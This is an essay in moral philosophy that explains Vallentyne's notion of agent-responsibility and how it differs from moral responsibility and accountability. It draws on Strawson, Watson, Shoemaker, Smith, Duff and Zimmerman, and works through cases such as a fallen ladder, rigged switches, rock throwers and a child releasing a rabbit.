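# Agent-Responsibility and Moral Responsibility

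## What can it mean to say that someone is responsible?

In moral philosophy, agent-responsibility is the relation between an agent and an outcome that suitably reflects her own autonomous choice. Peter Vallentyne, who set out the notion, distinguishes it from moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity to understand moral considerations, and from moral accountability, which consists of duties and liabilities. In everyday speech, the word "responsible" can have any of these three meanings, among many others.

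According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, the word "responsibility" became established in European languages only toward the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about governments that answer to the people, and John Stuart Mill still used it mainly in that way. Twentieth-century philosophers applied it to individuals and asked whether anyone could be responsible for her conduct if the laws of nature determine everything that happens. The concern behind that question is far older than the word, since Aristotle asked which circumstances, such as force or ignorance, release a person from blame.

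### Four people and a broken window

Suppose a painter's ladder falls through the front window of a house. Ana knocked it over when a cyclist swerved into her and she fell against it. The ladder gave way because Carl, who has a grudge against the homeowner, had untied it that morning, hoping it would fall through the window. Ben, the foreman, had the job of securing the ladder and had checked the ropes an hour before Carl untied them. Dora owns the painting firm and had promised in the contract to make good any damage, whoever caused it. In ordinary English, we can say that each of these four people is or was responsible, but the word means something different each time.

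Ana is causally responsible. Things as well as people can be responsible in this sense, as when a mechanic finds that a faulty gasket was responsible for a breakdown. Ben had what Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, calls a role responsibility, a task that comes with a position or a relationship. The plural usually has this sense (a parent's responsibilities), and so does the phrase "moral responsibility" when a speaker means that a country ought to help its neighbour. Carl is responsible in the sense that he is to blame, and Dora in the sense that she has to pay.

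One person can fill several of these places. In Tognazzini's example, a guest at a party knocks over an expensive vase. If he did it out of malice, he caused the breakage, the host has grounds to resent him, and a court may order him to pay. If it was an accident, he still caused the breakage, but the host no longer has grounds to resent him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* similarly describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She clearly caused it, but her moral responsibility for it is in question. Philosophers commonly name two conditions for blaming someone who caused a harm, control and knowledge. Carl meets both, while Ana had no control over her fall and no way of knowing about the rope.

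A statement is *deontic* if it concerns what is obligatory, permitted, forbidden or owed. In *Philosophical Analysis of Two Types of Legal Responsibility*, Juzaszek (2021) contrasts deontic judgments with "hypological" ones, a distinction he credits to the philosopher M. J. Zimmerman. For example, the judgment that it was wrong of Anna to kill Adam is deontic, while the judgment that she is responsible for killing him is hypological.

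| Statement | Sense of "responsible" | Deontic content |
|---|---|---|
| Ana knocked the ladder through the window | causal | none |
| Ben had to keep the ladder secure | role | a duty, which he had before anything broke |
| Carl is to blame for the window | moral | a wrong done, and a liability to censure |
| Dora must pay for the glass | liability | a duty to pay |

Carl's row combines deontic and non-deontic elements. The deontic elements are the implication that he did something forbidden, which is part of blaming him, and the liability to some sanction that many philosophers include in blameworthiness. The non-deontic element is that Carl chose to untie the ladder, knew what would probably follow, and it followed. This is more than a report of causes, since it would be false of Ana, but it does not state what anybody owes or deserves. Several philosophers allow that a person can be responsible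 for conduct that earns neither praise nor blame, which gives some precedent for treating this element separately. Vallentyne's notion is an attempt to isolate and define it.

### Resentment and the demand for goodwill

Most philosophers who write about moral responsibility today start from cases like Carl's and the feelings they provoke. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, the pain may be as sharp as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will not resent him in the same way. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, based an account of responsibility on this familiar difference. He used the term "reactive attitudes" for responses such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which people have to the good will, ill will or indifference in one another's conduct. He held that these attitudes rest on a standing demand that others show us a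 certain degree of regard. The counterpart of resentment is indignation when we see someone else wronged, and guilt when we are at fault ourselves.

Strawson then asked what makes people drop their resentment, and sorted the pleas into two groups. In the first, which includes "I didn't know" and "somebody pushed me", the speaker denies that this injury showed any ill will, but remains as fully a member of the moral community as before. The second group includes hypnosis, severe mental disorder and early childhood. These pleas concern the agent and not just the act, because they imply that we cannot make the usual demand of her, either for now or at all. Gary Watson later named the first group excuses and the second exemptions. Ana has an excuse, while Carl would have an exemption if he turned out to have been in the grip of an insane delusion when he untied the ladder.

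People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward a person with an exemption. They see her as someone to treat, train, manage or avoid. They may fight her or negotiate with her, but they cannot quarrel or really reason with her. Strawson added that we can see normal adults this way too, out of curiosity or to escape the strains of involvement, though not for long.

Strawson can be read as saying that being morally responsible is simply being the target of the reactive attitudes. Tognazzini reports that most philosophers now think this confuses being responsible with being treated as responsible, so they define a morally responsible person as an *appropriate* target of those attitudes. This change answers a serious objection from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that if a community's practice simply constituted the facts about responsibility, nobody could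 criticise the community for blaming the wrong people. R. Jay Wallace accepts that the facts depend on our practices but thinks such criticism is still possible, because those practices already contain a commitment to fairness by which they can be judged.

Some accounts of responsibility don't start from resentment. Moritz Schlick in 1930 and J. J. C. Smart in 1961 defended forward-looking accounts, on which a responsible agent is one whose future conduct can be influenced by praise, blame or punishment. These accounts explain why scolding Carl is useful and scolding the wind is pointless. They have trouble explaining why we blame a particular person for what she has already done, and critics object that on some versions it could be right to blame someone known to be innocent if enough good came of it. The ledger view, which Tognazzini takes from Zimmerman, compares responsibility to credits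 and debits in a person's moral account, which depend on facts about her alone, whatever anyone feels or does about them. Marina Oshana's accountability view, on which a responsible person is one who ought to explain herself, falls between the ledger view and accounts based on resentment.

The choice among these starting points matters to anyone who wants a notion of responsibility without moral content, because defining responsibility as fitness for resentment builds in a moral demand.

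### Determinism

Strawson's lecture was meant to settle, or at least calm, the old dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Incompatibilists think that if determinism is true, nobody has the free will that moral responsibility requires. In Peter van Inwagen's version of their best-known argument, our acts in a deterministic world follow from the laws of nature and events before our birth. Neither of those is up to us, so our acts are not up to us. Among incompatibilists, libertarians conclude that determinism is false and that people do act freely, while hard determinists accept determinism and conclude that nobody is free. Compatibilists deny that determinism rules out free will. On their view, as Shoemaker (2020) puts it in *Responsibility*, freedom depends on an action having the right kind of causes, which may include the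 agent's own desires and decisions. Many of them also doubt that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. In an example Harry Frankfurt published in 1969, Black is ready to make Jones perform a certain action if Jones shows any sign of not doing it, but Jones does it on his own and Black never steps in. Frankfurt argued that Jones could not have done otherwise and yet seems responsible. Incompatibilists reply that the example either assumes determinism, and so begs the question, or leaves Jones some alternative after all.

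Strawson's contribution was to examine the pleas people actually accept, none of which amounts to "determinism is true". Determinism would not make every injury an accident or everyone deluded. He also thought that people could not give up the reactive attitudes entirely because of a theory, and that asking for a justification of the whole framework misunderstands it. The argument about pleas is stronger, but it has a gap. As Paul Russell has argued, determinism might show that normal adults lack some capacity that matters for responsibility, even though it does not show that they are abnormal. Vallentyne's distinction does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because one can ask what sort of choice links an agent to an outcome before asking whether anyone in a deterministic world makes such choices.

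### One kind of moral responsibility, or two, or three?

Shoemaker needed every letter of the alphabet to label the theories of responsibility that philosophers had proposed over some sixty years. The field is disordered partly because it is unclear whether these theories all describe the same thing.

Watson raised that doubt in 1996, in an exchange with Susan Wolf. Wolf had criticised theories on which a person is responsible for whatever flows from her "real self", meaning roughly the values by which she governs her will. She thought such theories yield only a superficial sort of responsibility, because they do not ask how the person came by those values. Watson replied that this responsibility is not superficial, but that there is also a second kind. His example is a vicious criminal who had a horribly abusive childhood. The man's cruelty expresses what he stands for, so we can fairly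 call him cruel, which is an *aretaic* appraisal, a judgment of virtue or vice. This is responsibility as attributability. Yet we hesitate to condemn and punish him, because such a childhood would probably have ruined us too. That hesitation concerns responsibility as accountability, which Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, summarises as a matter of whether it is fair to apply sanctions to him for what he did. Watson meant these as two kinds of responsibility that one person can have at once, but later writers came to read them as names for rival theories, as Luvisotto observes in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*.

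Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, put a third kind of responsibility between the two. T. M. Scanlon had tied responsibility in 1998 to attitudes that are sensitive to a person's judgments about reasons. Shoemaker argued that this approach conflates attributability with answerability and neglects the importance of accountability. His examples of the three kinds follow.

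- **Attributability.** The mother of a serial killer goes on caring for her son although she judges him worthless. Her love belongs to who she is, and one may appraise her for it, but there is no point in asking her to justify it, since on Shoemaker's account it does not rest on reasons.
- **Answerability.** George gives his wife Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, whatever hints she drops. One can ask George for his reasons and think less of him for them. Martha is disappointed and stops hoping.
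- **Accountability.** Martha discovers that George has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. He has flouted a demand that defines their relationship, and this exposes him to anger and sanction.

Angela Smith thinks there is only one kind of responsibility. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply to Shoemaker, she holds that a person is responsible for something if and only if it reflects her evaluative judgments, so that it makes sense in principle to ask her to justify it. It makes sense to ask someone to justify her contempt for a colleague, even if she never chose to feel it, but not her height or her heartbeat. Whether she deserves criticism depends on whether what she did or felt also violates a moral norm.

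Smith gives two arguments against treating attributability as a separate kind of responsibility. The first is that the mother does have reasons for her feeling, which lie in the history she shares with her son. A woman who gave the boy up at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel the same. Smith concedes that examples alone cannot settle the point and that this one will not convince Shoemaker, who can say that the shared history explains the feeling without justifying it. Her second argument is stronger. Shoemaker counts a feature as attributable if it is central to a person's motives and explains her conduct in moral matters. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can meet that standard. Yet we do not call someone a coward because fear of contamination keeps her indoors, and if we had called a man a bad friend for never visiting the hospital, we would take it back on learning of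 his disorder. Smith concludes that aretaic appraisals presuppose answerability.

The same example is also a problem for Smith's own view, as she admits in a footnote. The sufferer's fears look very much like mistaken evaluative judgments about what is dangerous, so her view seems to make the sufferer answerable. Smith says only that she would try to show that such disorders lack the required link between attitude and judgment. Until someone shows this, the example counts against both accounts.

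Smith's argument about accountability is simpler. She changes the carnation story so that Martha finally loses patience and asks George, with open resentment, why he bothers. Nothing about George or his conduct has changed. If the outburst changed the kind of responsibility he bore, then his kind of responsibility would depend on her mood, which is absurd. The affairs are a worse failing than the flowers and warrant a harsher response, but Smith places all these responses on one continuum and holds that they presuppose only that George is answerable.

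This works well against anyone who defines accountability by the sanction that actually follows, but less well against a definition by the type of norm the agent broke. Smith herself notes that Shoemaker uses both. George broke a basic demand of marriage with the affairs and merely fell short of a hope with the carnations, and that difference does not depend on Martha's temper. Smith can still say that a difference between norms is not a difference between kinds of responsibility. That seems right, and it separates the question of how conduct belongs to a person from the question of what follows from the norms it broke, which people usually answer together when they blame someone. Scanlon's position has changed since Shoemaker discussed it. By Smith's account, his 2008 book backs away from the idea that moral criticism carries an implicit demand for justification, which she still accepts.

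### "Answerable" and "accountable" outside the seminar

The everyday word is looser than Smith's term. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, stays closer to ordinary usage. You come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and I tell you that I drove into it. You would not blame me straight away, but you would expect an explanation, and you could criticise me for walking off with a shrug. I am answerable for the damage, but whether I am also *liable* to blame depends on my answer. I have a justification if I swerved to miss a child, and an excuse if the steering failed although I had maintained the car conscientiously. I would have nothing to answer for only if I had been unconscious at the wheel after an unforeseeable fit, or if somebody else was the driver.

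When the steering fails, Duff's driver is answerable for the accident without being at fault. On Smith's account, the driver is not answerable, because the swerve reflects no judgment of the driver's. Ana also owes the householder at least a brief explanation of how she came to fall against the ladder, though she is not answerable for the window in Smith's sense. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré likewise defended a conception of responsibility broad enough to include people whom nobody should blame.

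Under English criminal law, a defendant usually has to answer only after the prosecution has proved both the act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. For some offences Parliament has moved closer to the moral practice that Duff describes. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, once the prosecution has proved that a person possessed a controlled drug, she must show that she neither knew nor suspected it, nor had reason to. She must answer for the possession before anyone has shown that she was at fault, though a good answer still clears her.

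"Accountable" is also used in different senses. For Watson and Shoemaker, an accountable person is open to resentment or sanction for failing to meet a demand. Vallentyne uses "moral accountability" to mean having duties or liabilities because of an outcome, and a duty to compensate is enough. Dora, whose contract requires her to pay for the window, is accountable only in Vallentyne's sense, because she has not failed to meet any demand and the householder has no reason to resent her.

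## What is agent-responsibility, and what does it leave out?

Vallentyne uses "agent-responsibility" for the relation between Carl, who untied the ladder, and the broken window, apart from anything Carl owes or deserves. In *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010, first published in 2008), he roughly defines a person as agent-responsible for a choice or an outcome to the extent that it "suitably reflects the exercise of her agency". He treats responsibility for a choice as a special case, in which the outcome is that the choice occurs.

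Most of the difficulty lies in the word "suitably", which Vallentyne spells out in three conditions: the agent makes an autonomous choice, the outcome has the right causal connection to that choice, and she believes, or reasonably ought to believe, that it does.

### How each condition can fail

In Vallentyne's version of the exploding switch, someone has secretly wired a woman's light switch to a bomb. She comes home, flicks the switch and sets off the explosion. She could not have known this would happen, so the belief condition fails. She is causally responsible for the explosion but not agent-responsible for it, though she is agent-responsible for flicking the switch.

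The same story, with a few changes, shows how the other conditions can fail. Suppose the woman knows about the wiring. If a gust of wind throws her against the switch, she makes no choice. If somebody produces her decision by stimulating her brain, she makes a choice, but it is not autonomous. She is not agent-responsible in either case, even though she knows about the wiring. Now suppose she knows about the wiring, wants the explosion and flicks the switch of her own accord, but a mouse has gnawed through the wire and a timer sets off the bomb at that moment. The causal condition fails because the explosion would have happened whatever she did.

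Vallentyne holds that an autonomous choice comes from the agent's capacity to reflect on her beliefs, desires and intentions and to control what she intends, and that it must be reasonably responsive to reasons. He thinks someone in an extreme panic probably does not choose autonomously, and neither does a three-year-old. He leaves open whether autonomy also requires the agent to endorse her desires on reflection, to "take ownership" of the choice in some other way, or to be able to choose otherwise. His subject is what people are responsible for once they have chosen autonomously, so his account relies on a theory of autonomy that it does not provide.

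Threats are harder to classify. In *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, Vallentyne (2011) lists irresistible duress separately from psychosis and panic, and gives the example of a credible threat to torture and kill someone's family. This makes sense because a person facing such a threat may deliberate clearly. In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, he explains many such cases by the small difference the choice makes. If the threat had already made it almost certain that the person would comply, her decision to do so raised that probability very little.

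Vallentyne concludes that a choice must make a difference to an outcome to meet the causal condition, and he assumes that it makes a difference only if it raises the objective chance of that outcome. It is not enough that the choice, the circumstances and the laws of nature together guarantee the outcome. Suppose it is bound to rain in a minute and a man opens his umbrella. Opening the umbrella, the circumstances and the laws together guarantee the rain, but he is plainly not responsible for it.

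On that assumption, if determinism is true, the chance of every outcome was already zero or one before anybody chose, so no choice raises it and nobody is agent-responsible for anything. Vallentyne accepts this conclusion, but the three conditions do not require it. A compatibilist can keep them and replace his causal test with a weaker one, and Vallentyne hopes that much of his framework would survive the change. In his view, omissions need no further condition, because someone who decides to do nothing has made a choice and can be responsible for its results, as with any other choice.

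Carolina Sartorio proposes a principle with a similar structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on moral responsibility. If an agent is responsible for one thing, that thing causes another, and she meets the relevant conditions of knowledge, then she is also responsible for the second thing. Vallentyne's belief condition covers what she ought to have known as well as what she knew. If a warning notice hung beside the switch and the woman did not bother to read it, she may well be agent-responsible for the explosion. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman would require more before blaming her, because they hold that a person is to blame for what she does in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something she did while knowing it was wrong. Vallentyne's standard demands more of the agent, but he does not argue for it. He mostly assumes cases in which the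 agent's beliefs are true or she is not responsible for their being false.

For simplicity, he also considers only agents who are making their first autonomous choice. A full account would include the agent's past. For example, a man who injures somebody while totally drunk may have had no autonomous control at the time, but he can be responsible for the injury because he chose to drink.

### Practice, norms and the ledger

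Two philosophers could accept all three conditions and still disagree about what agent-responsibility consists in. Vallentyne distinguishes three conceptions. On the *social practice* conception, which he associates with Strawson, a person is agent-responsible for an outcome if and only if the norms of our social practice make some reactive attitude toward her appropriate. The *normative* conception replaces the norms of our practice with those of a correct normative perspective, such as morality or prudence. The *metaphysical* or *ledger* conception requires only that the outcome suitably reflect her exercise of agency, without reference to attitudes.

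Vallentyne objects to the social practice conception for much the same reason as Fischer and Ravizza, namely that practices can be wrong. He grants that we cannot step entirely outside our practices, but thinks we can criticise some of them by reflecting on them as a whole, which is close to Wallace's reply. He sets this conception aside without claiming to have settled the matter.

The choice between the normative and metaphysical conceptions matters much less to him. He assumes that some reactive attitude toward a person is appropriate, from a correct normative perspective, if and only if the outcome suitably reflects her agency, so the two conceptions pick out the same cases. He uses the metaphysical one, which leaves the link with blame and praise out of the concept. That link is then a substantive claim, and someone who rejects it can still use the notion of agent-responsibility.

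According to Cuypers (2019), in *The Strawsonian and Ledger Conception of Moral Responsibility*, ledger theorists and followers of Strawson can agree that people are responsible exactly when resentment or some other reactive attitude is appropriate, but they explain this differently. Followers of Strawson hold that a person is responsible because the attitude is appropriate, while ledger theorists hold that the attitude is appropriate because of what stands on the person's record. Cuypers compares this to a disagreement between a utilitarian and a virtue ethicist, who might agree that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would do it. The utilitarian would add that the act is right because it maximises wellbeing, and the virtue ethicist that it is right because the virtuous person would do it.

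Cuypers tests the two views on the last human survivor of a nuclear war, who tortures the last surviving kitten for fun and knows that this is wrong. No community is left to make demands of him. The ledger theorist says that he is as much to blame as anyone else would be. A follower of Strawson can reply that blameworthiness is a relation between people, so it no longer exists when only one person is left. Cuypers leaves the dispute open, and the example will probably persuade only those who already lean toward the ledger view.

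Zimmerman, the main defender of the ledger view, warns that the ledger is only a metaphor. As Cuypers reconstructs Zimmerman's view, an act gives a person a credit or a debit only if she controlled it and knew that it was right or wrong. In *Responsibility and False Beliefs*, Vallentyne (2011) keeps the idea of a record but drops the requirement of moral knowledge. His record is of the agent's exercise of autonomous agency, and it can include outcomes that she never considered in moral terms.

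Agent-responsibility makes reactive attitudes appropriate only "in principle". It makes sense to ask whether a thief deserves praise or blame for the theft, but not whether he deserves blame for the rain. Agent-responsibility doesn't determine which response is fitting. If the thief had little chance of being caught, he may deserve praise on prudential grounds and blame on moral ones. Even within morality, we need a further theory of what makes people blameworthy. Not everyone separates these questions so sharply. According to Vallentyne (2006), the philosopher Susan Hurley uses "responsibility" for something that licenses praise and blame and also implies at least some moral accountability.

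### Responsibility without moral understanding

A woman lies on the beach all day, knowing that she will get sunburned, and she does. She can examine her beliefs and desires, change her plans and pursue her own interests, but she is completely insensitive to moral considerations. Vallentyne says that she can still be agent-responsible for her sunburn. In his view, moral responsibility arguably also requires a capacity to be aware of moral considerations, which she lacks. So anyone who is morally responsible for an outcome is also agent-responsible for it, but the reverse does not hold.

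The sunburn example is persuasive partly because nothing moral is at stake, so understanding it takes no conscience. Wolf's story of JoJo is a harder test. JoJo grows up as the son of an evil dictator, becomes the same kind of sadistic tyrant, and is content with the desires that lead him to imprison and torture his subjects. Wolf argues that JoJo's upbringing left him unable to see that he acts wrongly, and that it may therefore be unfair to hold him responsible. In Vallentyne's terms, JoJo can be agent-responsible for the imprisonments because he plans them, foresees them and brings them about. If Wolf is right about his incapacity, JoJo may still lack moral responsibility for them.

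Agent-responsibility leaves out a requirement of Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, that the agent be responsive to moral reasons. In their theory, a responsible agent acts from a psychological mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons. Such an agent recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern, so that if they accept one reason as sufficient, they also accept a stronger one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fischer and Ravizza also require that some of the reasons recognised be moral ones, which rules out agents with no grasp of morality. Vallentyne cites their book when he remarks that agent-responsibility resembles what others call moral responsibility for outcomes, but doesn't require responsiveness to moral reasons.

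His "arguably" is needed because the claim is disputed. Scanlon, Smith and other philosophers whom critics call attributionists deny that blame requires an ability to recognise moral considerations. They hold that conduct can express contempt for other people even if the agent could not have seen what was wrong with it. If they are right, JoJo may be morally responsible, and Vallentyne's two notions differ less than he supposes.

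### Responsibility without duties

The second kind of moral content that agent-responsibility lacks is any implication for what people owe. Vallentyne's notion of moral accountability covers the agent's own duties and liabilities, but also whether other people have a duty to bear a burden that falls on her. The bather's agent-responsibility for her burn therefore does not settle whether her neighbours ought to help pay for her treatment. The answer depends on a further moral theory, and such theories differ.

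On most theories, but not all, people are accountable only for outcomes they are agent-responsible for. Under strict liability, for example, a person has to compensate those she harms even if she could not have foreseen the harm. In *Responsibility and compensation rights*, Vallentyne asks whether someone who never put others at risk has a right to full compensation from a person who infringes her rights, or to less if that person had little agent-responsibility for the harm. This would hardly be an open question if accountability were part of the meaning of agent-responsibility.

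Vallentyne himself accepts one liability that does not require agent-responsibility, and he illustrates it with the light switch. A man is about to flick a switch that will set off a bomb and cost a woman ten units of wellbeing. He cannot know this. She has three options:

- do nothing and lose ten units
- escape unhurt by doing ten units of harm to him
- reduce her own loss to one unit by doing two units of harm to him.

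Vallentyne counts harm to the man and harm to the woman equally, so he looks for the option with the smallest total harm. That is the last option, with three units, and he concludes that she may do the man up to two units of harm. If the man is fully agent-responsible for the ten units, although he still could not have known that he was acting wrongly, Vallentyne raises the permitted total by ten, from three to thirteen. The woman may then do him ten units of harm to protect herself completely.

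The man's agent-responsibility thus increases what she may do to him, but he would be liable to some defensive harm even without it. Vallentyne places this view between two others. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that the man would get no extra protection if he were not responsible, while Jeff McMahan would then protect him much like an innocent bystander. Vallentyne admits that he has no compelling argument for raising the limit by exactly the amount of harm for which the man is responsible. The three philosophers disagree about what morality permits, but they could all accept the same description of what the man chose, caused and knew.

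A person may also act wrongly without being agent-responsible for the result. Suppose the explosion in the hall kills a neighbour. Many philosophers think an act's wrongness depends on its actual consequences, so they would say the woman who flicked the switch acted wrongly. Others think it depends on the evidence the agent had, and would say she did nothing wrong. On either view, she is not agent-responsible for the death. Vallentyne makes a similar point about character, though only as a view one could hold. Someone with a strong disposition to commit atrocities may be vicious and yet have little agent-responsibility for her choices if they come mainly from her genes and early childhood.

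Responsibility always concerns a particular outcome, so a person can also be responsible for one aspect of a single act but not another. Suppose a man deliberately shoots a woman in the arm because all the available evidence indicates that she is about to commit mass murder, but she is innocent. He is agent-responsible for her injury but not for acting impermissibly, because he could not have known that she was innocent. A trespasser who unknowingly tramples valuable flowers is responsible for acting impermissibly, because she knows she has no right to be there, but she is not responsible for the damage if she could not have known about the flowers.

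### The rock throwers

Two people, alike in every respect and in the same situation, each throw a rock at a window, intending to break it. A gust of wind blows one rock off course, and only the other breaks the glass. Vallentyne argues that, strictly speaking, neither person is responsible for breaking the window. One didn't break it, and the other broke it only because no gust blew her rock off course, which in no way reflects her agency. He asks how it could be appropriate to blame her for that. Vallentyne's later version of the case has no element of chance. Each thrower is certain that her rock will break the window, but one rock is too fragile to do it, and a rock's hardness doesn't reflect anyone's agency either.

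The same things went on in both throwers' minds, and Vallentyne calls responsibility for this *narrow*. A person is narrowly responsible, at most, for the outcomes that she believed or intended her choice to have, whether or not they came about. She is *broadly* responsible for an outcome if she caused it by an autonomous choice and either foresaw it or reasonably should have. Suppose a third thrower throws a rock at a tree, with no reason to suspect that there is a house behind it, and breaks a window. She caused the damage but is not broadly responsible for it.

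| Thrower | Caused the breakage | Narrowly responsible for | Broadly responsible for the breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the window and hits it | yes | intending to break the window | yes |
| Aims at the window and fails | no | intending to break the window | no |
| Aims at the tree and hits the window | yes | intending to hit the tree | no |

Vallentyne regards narrow responsibility as the strictest kind, but he uses "agent-responsibility" without qualification for the broad kind. He does so because people who believe in moral accountability want to hold the successful thrower accountable for breaking the window as well as for her intention. The other thrower intended just as much harm but didn't break a window.

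These cases raise the problem of moral luck, because chance seems to affect how we should judge the throwers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes a compromise that Zimmerman and others favour, in which luck changes what people are responsible for but not how blameworthy they are. A successful murderer is responsible for a death and a failed murderer is not, but both can be equally to blame. Vallentyne reaches a similar result with his two notions, which he compares to Zimmerman's "direct" and "indirect" responsibility. Andrew Khoury goes further and holds that only a person's willings, never their outcomes, can make her blameworthy. This is close to keeping narrow responsibility and discarding the broad kind.

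Vallentyne's remarks about blame do not fit together easily. He says that reactive attitudes toward a person are appropriate in principle if and only if she is agent-responsible, in the broad sense, for the outcome. Yet he also thinks that gusts of wind and fragile rocks should not affect blame, which would tie blame to narrow responsibility. One can reconcile the two claims by reading "in principle" weakly. It may be appropriate to blame the successful thrower *for the window*, although the broken window does not make her deserve more blame. On that reading, broad responsibility matters mainly for questions such as who should pay.

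### What false beliefs do to the record

A woman with a rigged switch and a thrower with a fragile rock both have false beliefs, but of different kinds. The woman's switch causes an explosion, which Vallentyne calls an *unforeseen* outcome, a real result that the agent did not expect. The thrower expects an *imaginary* outcome, one that has no basis in reality. Similarly, if someone flicks a broken switch to light the hall, the lighting of the hall is imaginary. If someone buys a lottery ticket and loses, winning was not an imaginary outcome, provided that she understood her chances, because it was a real possibility.

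We can exclude unforeseen outcomes from what an agent is responsible for, provided she is not responsible for failing to foresee them, because they played no part in her deliberation. Imaginary outcomes, which she expects but which do not occur, leave nothing to exclude. They still affect broad responsibility, as Vallentyne's example of a doctor shows. A benevolent doctor performs an operation that she knows will be extremely painful, because she believes it will save the patient's life. In fact the patient will die whatever she does, and the operation only adds pain. Although the doctor foresaw the pain and inflicted it intentionally, she is clearly less to blame than a doctor who inflicted the same pain without expecting any benefit.

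It is hard to say how the imagined benefit changes the record. We cannot add a saved life, because no life was saved. A record of everything the doctor believed would describe her narrow responsibility, but the question is about what she did to the patient. We also cannot remove some of the pain to allow for her good intentions, because nothing determines which pains to remove. Vallentyne therefore divides the record into two accounts. The basic account contains the foreseen effects of her choice, for which she is presumptively responsible, in this case the pain. The imaginary account contains the benefit she wrongly expected. The accounts stay separate, but we need both to judge how much blame she deserves.

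Vallentyne rejects the simpler proposal that a false belief excuses an agent whenever she would have acted differently without it. Suppose a woman goes out into the rain without an umbrella, knowing that she will get wet, only because she falsely believes that her house is about to collapse. She would otherwise have stayed in, so the proposal would clear her of all responsibility for getting wet. But a man with the same false belief might take the trouble to find his umbrella first. Vallentyne argues that, compared with him, she has at least some responsibility for being wet.

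Vallentyne's own proposal compares two numbers. He illustrates it with prudential value, or how good or bad an outcome is for the agent. Suppose she has three options and correctly foresees the real results of each, but also imagines benefits that do not exist. The baseline is the average value of her options, weighted by how likely she was to choose each. It is 7.9 for the real results and 17.8 for the results she expects. The impact of a choice is the difference between its value and the baseline.

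| Choice | Likelihood | Real value | Believed value | Real impact | Believed impact | Value she is responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10 | 20 | +2.1 | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| B | 20% | 0 | 14 | −7.9 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| C | 10% | 9 | 10 | +1.1 | −7.8 | none |

If the real and believed impacts have the same sign, she is responsible for whichever is closer to zero. If they have opposite signs, she is responsible for no value. Choice A improves her situation, but by less than she believes, so she is responsible only for the real gain. Choice B causes a larger loss than she expects, so she is responsible only for the loss she expected. Choice C turns out slightly better than the baseline although she thought it much worse, and Vallentyne considers her beliefs too far from reality for her to get credit or blame for the value. False expectations can therefore reduce or remove responsibility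 for value, but never increase it. The rule has no sudden jumps, since her responsibility for a real loss shrinks gradually to zero as the loss she expects approaches zero.

Vallentyne calls the analysis very speculative and says he would not be surprised if it were wrong. He suspects, but does not argue, that it also works for moral value. Applied to the doctor, the analysis would go further than his opening judgment that she is "at least partly excused". The pain made things worse, but she believed she was making them better, so the signs differ and she is responsible for no bad value at all. The pain remains in her basic account, and in Duff's sense she would still have to answer for it, perhaps by telling the family what she had hoped to achieve.

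The rule looks less generous when the false belief is malicious. Suppose a man puts a bitter but harmless powder in his rival's coffee, believing it will kill him. In the broad sense, he is responsible only for making the coffee bitter, because nobody died. But in the narrow sense he is responsible for trying to kill his rival, just as he would be if the powder had been poison.

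## Can a child be agent-responsible without being morally responsible?

Adults who are completely insensitive to moral considerations, like Vallentyne's sunbather, are rare. Children are a more familiar reason to separate agent-responsibility from moral responsibility, because adults often say that a child did something on purpose but don't blame her as they would an adult.

Suppose that Elsie, who is six, opens her neighbour's rabbit hutch. She has watched the rabbit sit there for days and wants to see it run. She knows that it will come out if she lifts the latch. She also knows that it can get under the fence, because it did so in the spring and the neighbour spent an hour catching it. The rabbit comes out, races round the garden and disappears under the fence, and nobody ever finds it.

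### Did the loss reflect Elsie's own choice?

Agent-responsibility requires an autonomous choice, a suitable causal link and a suitable belief. To judge whether Elsie chose autonomously, we can ask what would have stopped her. If she would have left the latch alone because of heavy rain or a friend's suggestion of a better game, her choice was responsive to reasons, even though neither reason is moral. The causal condition is easy to meet, since the rabbit was very unlikely to escape by itself.

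Elsie did not know that the rabbit would get lost, but she knew there was a real chance it would, even though a six-year-old cannot put a number on that chance. When Vallentyne assumes that agents have true beliefs about an uncertain outcome, he means only that they know how likely it is. Elsie is therefore agent-responsible for the loss as well as for the run round the garden.

Elsie's age matters more if she had never seen the rabbit escape. Vallentyne's belief condition covers what an agent reasonably ought to believe, and an adult ought to have checked the fence first. If we held Elsie to an adult's standard, she would be agent-responsible for a loss she could hardly have thought of, and it is difficult to see how that loss reflects her agency. It makes more sense to ask what a child her age could be expected to foresee. By that standard, she is agent-responsible for letting the rabbit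 out but not for losing it.

If Elsie were three, she would probably also fail the autonomy condition, as Vallentyne's remark about three-year-olds implies, so the example needs an older child. The table shows how the verdicts change with her age and understanding, assuming, as he suggests, that moral responsibility requires a capacity to be aware of moral considerations.

| Elsie's age and understanding | Agent-responsible for the loss | Morally responsible for the loss |
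|---|---|---|
| Three, and lifts the latch to see what happens | probably not | no |
| Six, and could not have guessed that the rabbit might leave the garden | no | no |
| Six, knows it might escape, but cannot see anyone else's interests as a reason | yes | no |
| Six, knows it might escape, and could see the neighbour's distress as a reason but doesn't think of it | yes | yes |
| Sixteen, with ordinary moral understanding | yes | yes |

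The two six-year-olds who know that the rabbit might escape could both lift the latch and laugh as it runs, without thinking of the neighbour. On this account, the child who has the required *capacity* for moral awareness is still morally responsible, even without using it. Adults who forget about other people's feelings are not usually excused for forgetting either.

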